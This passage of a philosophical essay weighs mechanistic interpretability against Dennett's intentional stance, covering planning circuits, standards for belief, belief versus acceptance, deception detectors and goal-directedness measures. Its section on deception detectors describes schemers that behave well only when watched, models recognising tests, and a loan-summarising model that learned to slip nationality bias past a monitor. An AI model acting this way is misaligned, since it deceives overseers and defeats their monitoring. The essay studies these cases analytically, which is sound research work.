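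Chalmers also considers the objection that computational facts are enough to predict and explain everything a network does. He agrees that they may be enough in principle and will often give better predictions. But he thinks such an explanation could be too hard for people to follow, would miss generalisations and would not show why the system acted. A mechanist can address the first two problems by looking for a simpler, higher-level causal model. The third claim is more doubtful. If a chess program moves its queen because its search gave that move the highest score, a mechanist who reports this has already explained why the program made the move. Chalmers needs a case where a good question about the system's reasons remains even when we have the best high-level causal model.

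### What "planning" adds to a circuit

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) offers a possible case, because it describes a Claude model as planning when it completes a rhyming couplet. The researchers used circuit tracing, which replaces parts of a model with simpler components that imitate them and then follows the connections between features. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green".

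We can describe the circuit without calling it a plan. An internal state forms early, makes a certain final word likely, and changes the words in between so that they lead up to it. Calling this a plan adds a rationale but no further cause. A writer who leaves the last word until the end may find that nothing both rhymes and makes sense, so it helps to choose that word early. This rationale explains why the circuit is useful and suggests where else to look for something similar, such as in other tasks where the ending restricts what can come before it.

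The word also implies things that may not be true of the model. Iwan Williams has asked whether features like these are intentions. According to Friedman and Duede, he concludes that they plausibly have the function of directing the output, and that they can concern words at least ten tokens ahead, but he doubts that they involve commitment. People who have decided on something normally stop being guided by the options they rejected, whereas "cat" may still influence a model that has selected "hat" as its last word. Friedman and Duede reply that rejected options influence people too, since we often choose a plan partly because it leaves a good plan B open.

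The circuit for one couplet cannot settle this, but a further experiment might. Someone with a backup plan turns to it when the first fails, so researchers could suppress the chosen word halfway through the line and see whether the model switches smoothly to the other one. The result would be an ordinary causal fact. Thinking in terms of plans would have helped researchers come up with the experiment, though a mechanist could have come up with it without doing so.

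### Four conditions for belief

Beliefs have received more attention than plans. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. They recommend looking inside models partly because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work on language models. An economist can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by letting the person choose which one pays them a dollar if it happens. A language model cannot receive the dollar, and it is unclear that it would care about money if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought in 2024 that models did too little for their behaviour to reveal much about their beliefs. That reason is now weaker, because models can run code, send emails and use many other tools.

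| Condition | What it requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know | "Widely believed" fits nearly the same statements as "true" |
| Coherence | Paraphrases get the same verdict, and a statement and its negation get opposite ones | Many properties other than belief are also coherent |
| Uniformity | One method of reading the state works across subjects | Truth directions can differ even between closely related kinds of statement |
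| Use | The model relies on the state to decide what to write | The right effect on the output depends on what the model is trying to do |

All four come in degrees. Coherence has the advantage that researchers can test it without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. Burns and colleagues used this idea to search for beliefs, but Herrmann and Levinstein argue that too many other properties pass the same test, including being believed by most Westerners.

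Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate how a model uses a belief with an example in which it must recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone who wants to stay dry in the rain. Researchers push the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the state is a belief, the model should now recommend the newspaper. But this prediction assumes that the model wants to help. If it wanted the person to get soaked, it would have recommended the apple already, and changing its belief about umbrellas might make no difference. Herrmann and Levinstein recognise this, and note that true beliefs are equally useful for telling the truth and for deceiving. So researchers cannot test for a belief without assuming something about the model's goals.

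Accuracy and coherence also resemble the assumptions Davidson and Dennett make when interpreting behaviour. Davidson held that we can't make sense of people unless we take most of their beliefs to be true and consistent, and Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge the connection. They also choose their conditions, especially uniformity, partly for their usefulness to the interpreter. Dennett could therefore regard their proposal as a search for an internal state that fits the intentional stance. He would disagree only about what follows if the search fails. Herrmann and Levinstein think it would then be much less helpful to say that models have beliefs, whereas Dennett would allow that the beliefs were tacit.

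In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Levinstein make a related case for internal evidence. According to Friedman and Duede, the paper argues that models have internal representations on several leading theories of representation. Goldstein and Levinstein then argue that it is easier to show that models also have beliefs and desires on theories that focus on internal states than on theories that focus on interpretation, because researchers have perfect access to a model's internals but only limited evidence from its behaviour. However, they find it unclear whether these internal states guide models' behaviour as beliefs should.

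### Believing and merely accepting

Acceptance, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, means treating something as true for practical purposes. A lawyer preparing a defence, for example, may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Friedman and Duede argue that current methods cannot distinguish acceptance from belief. An accepted claim can be true, fit with other accepted claims, concern any subject and guide what someone does, so it could satisfy all four conditions.

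The difference between belief and acceptance appears only when circumstances change. Belief depends on the evidence, so it should stay the same when only the practical stakes change, whereas acceptance can change with the stakes. A lawyer, for example, may stop treating her client as innocent as soon as she leaves the courtroom. A probe trained to sort true sentences from false ones is too crude to detect this difference. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should first study what models do in many situations, then use the results to decide what to look for inside them.

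They support this with an example from neuroscience, taken from Krakauer and colleagues. Some fish produce weak electric fields and find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in those fields. Researchers had studied how the fish react to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They discovered only by watching the fish hunt that such signals are mainly for communication and that prey produces much narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

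Friedman and Duede also describe an experiment in which Geng and colleagues asked language models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and had them choose an action, such as using disposable or reusable utensils. The models then read documents, did research or took part in a debate. Afterwards, both their stated views and their choices had shifted significantly. Friedman and Duede admit that the stated views may not be beliefs, but they think anyone deciding how far to trust a model needs to know about such shifts.

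Friedman and Duede make a good case for watching behaviour first, and the study of the fish also ended with a discovery inside the fish. However, their argument about acceptance counts against only one way of using probes. Researchers could keep the evidence in a prompt fixed, change how much depends on the answer, and apply the same probe each time. If the probe's reading changed with the stakes, the state would look more like acceptance than belief. Friedman and Duede say that designing a suitable dataset would be a research task in itself, but so would designing a behavioural test that separates evidence from stakes. They have shown that no measurement in a single setting, internal or behavioural, can establish that a model believes something.

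### Systems that act alike for different reasons

Mechanists have a strong objection to relying on behaviour alone. One model might behave well because it aims to be helpful, and another because it expects to be watched. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) note in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers often argue that only interpretability can catch a capable schemer, because its behaviour would be extremely hard to distinguish from an honest model's.

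Some of Dennett's admirers seem not to allow for this difference. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post written in his memory, holds that behaviour is all there is to evaluate. One commenter objected that Dennett himself criticised behaviourism and expected explanations of beliefs and goals to refer to internal states.

Dennett can accept that the two models have different reasons, because they would act differently in some situation, such as one in which both were certain that nobody was checking. But researchers may be unable to create that situation, because a capable model might recognise it as a test. In that case, evidence from inside the model may be the best they can get before it does any harm. So even if Dennett is right about what makes it true that a system has a certain goal, behaviour can be a poor way of finding out whether it has that goal.

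Before relying on a deception detector, though, researchers need to test it on examples of deception and honesty, and Smith and colleagues argue that there aren't enough good examples. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Labeling an example as deceptive therefore means making a claim about what the model believes and intends.

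Some apparent deception may be only a reflex. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays, may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, it is probably acting from habit. The same question arises about a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It could have been hiding its reasons, or it could just have acquired a habit of describing some people more harshly.

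In other cases, the model may be playing a part. One widely used test tells a model that it is a US Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, that there has been a security breach, and that the President is asking about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice. It may have been writing a lie for a character, as a novelist does, without trying to deceive the reader.

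The prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it said it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They suggest that the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, which would make its answer false but honest.

The easiest examples of deception to label are those in which a model writes out its intention to deceive before it answers. But a detector that works on these may only have learned to recognise written talk of deception, and could miss a model that deceives people without writing its reasons down, which is the kind people most need it to catch. Smith and colleagues recommend giving a model closely related prompts that should change its beliefs and seeing how its actions change, as one might test the dog with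 a sceptical owner.

The detector is supposed to find intentions inside the model, but nobody can check that it works without first interpreting some models from the outside. This supports Dennett's view of how interpretation has to begin. Having an intention may still be more than being open to such an interpretation. Pain, for example, does not consist in what patients say about it, even though doctors had to rely on their reports to learn which nerves were involved.

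### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Other researchers have tried to base a measure on the intentional stance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. The measure compares the best prediction based on a goal with a prediction that treats every action as equally likely.

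Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. It moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The goal-based prediction doesn't require the mouse to be perfect. It assumes only that the mouse pursues the cheese with some level of success and otherwise acts as randomly as possible, so the version that fits best gives "towards the cheese" a probability of 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same average for a coin toss:

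$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2-\ln 0.5\approx 0.19$$

A mouse that always went to the cheese would get the maximum score here, $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its direction depends just as reliably on where the cheese is.

The score depends on which goal we test. Suppose someone else thinks the mouse just wants to be at the left end:

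| What happens | Score for "get the cheese" | Score for "go left" |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese at either end, mouse goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Cheese at either end, mouse always goes towards it | 0.69 | 0 |
| Cheese at either end, mouse always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Cheese always on the left, mouse always goes left | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the cheese can be at either end and a mouse always goes left, a researcher who considered only cheese as a goal would conclude that the mouse has no goal. If the cheese is always on the left, getting the cheese and going left fit the mouse's behavior equally well, just as "cow" and "grass" fit equally well when every cow in the training images stood on grass. The obvious way to tell the two goals apart is to move the cheese, but someone has to think of doing so.

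MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They point out that any system that always acts the same way in the same situation can get the maximum score for the goal of performing its own actions, so measuring how strongly a language model aims at the text it produces would not be very informative. They also think reverse-engineering a network might reveal which variables its goals concern, and that these findings could hold up better in new situations than a measure based on behaviour. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes a similar measure, for which a researcher has to choose two ways of generating policies, one less goal-directed than the other. The measure divides the probability of a system's behaviour under the more goal-directed way by its probability under the less goal-directed one.

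An earlier proposal compares the intentional stance with a rival description of the same behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate whether a system's actions are better explained by a goal or by a rule for responding to inputs. If $M_g$ is the probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed actions, $M_d$ is the probability that the device descriptions give to them, and both kinds of description start out equally likely, then

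$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{actions})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device description, the triangle chose each move based on its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. Under the agent description, it headed for a balloon by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured the agent description by about 940 to one.

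In another test, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then changed course for another. When Orseau and colleagues assumed that agents stick to one goal, the odds favored the device description by about a trillion to one. When they allowed agents to change goals along the way, the odds favored the agent description by about 700 trillion to one. The triangle's path was the same in both cases, so the reversal came entirely from the observer's assumption about what an agent can do.

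So an interpreter who uses these tests still chooses which goals to consider, what counts as pursuing them and which rival descriptions to allow. But she has to state those choices before she sees the result, which then depends on the system's behaviour and may not be what she expected.

How much the mechanist and Dennett disagree also depends on which descriptions are being compared. Orseau and colleagues mention the part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that suggests moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. But suppose that a device description can be any computer program, that shorter programs count as more likely, and that running time doesn't matter. One such program takes a goal as input and works out what an agent with that goal would do. Any description of an agent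 can then be turned into a device description that is longer by at most the length of this program. The best device description of a good Go player might therefore consist of the goal of winning and a procedure for working out how to achieve it. A mechanist could call that a causal model of the player, and Dennett could call it the intentional stance.
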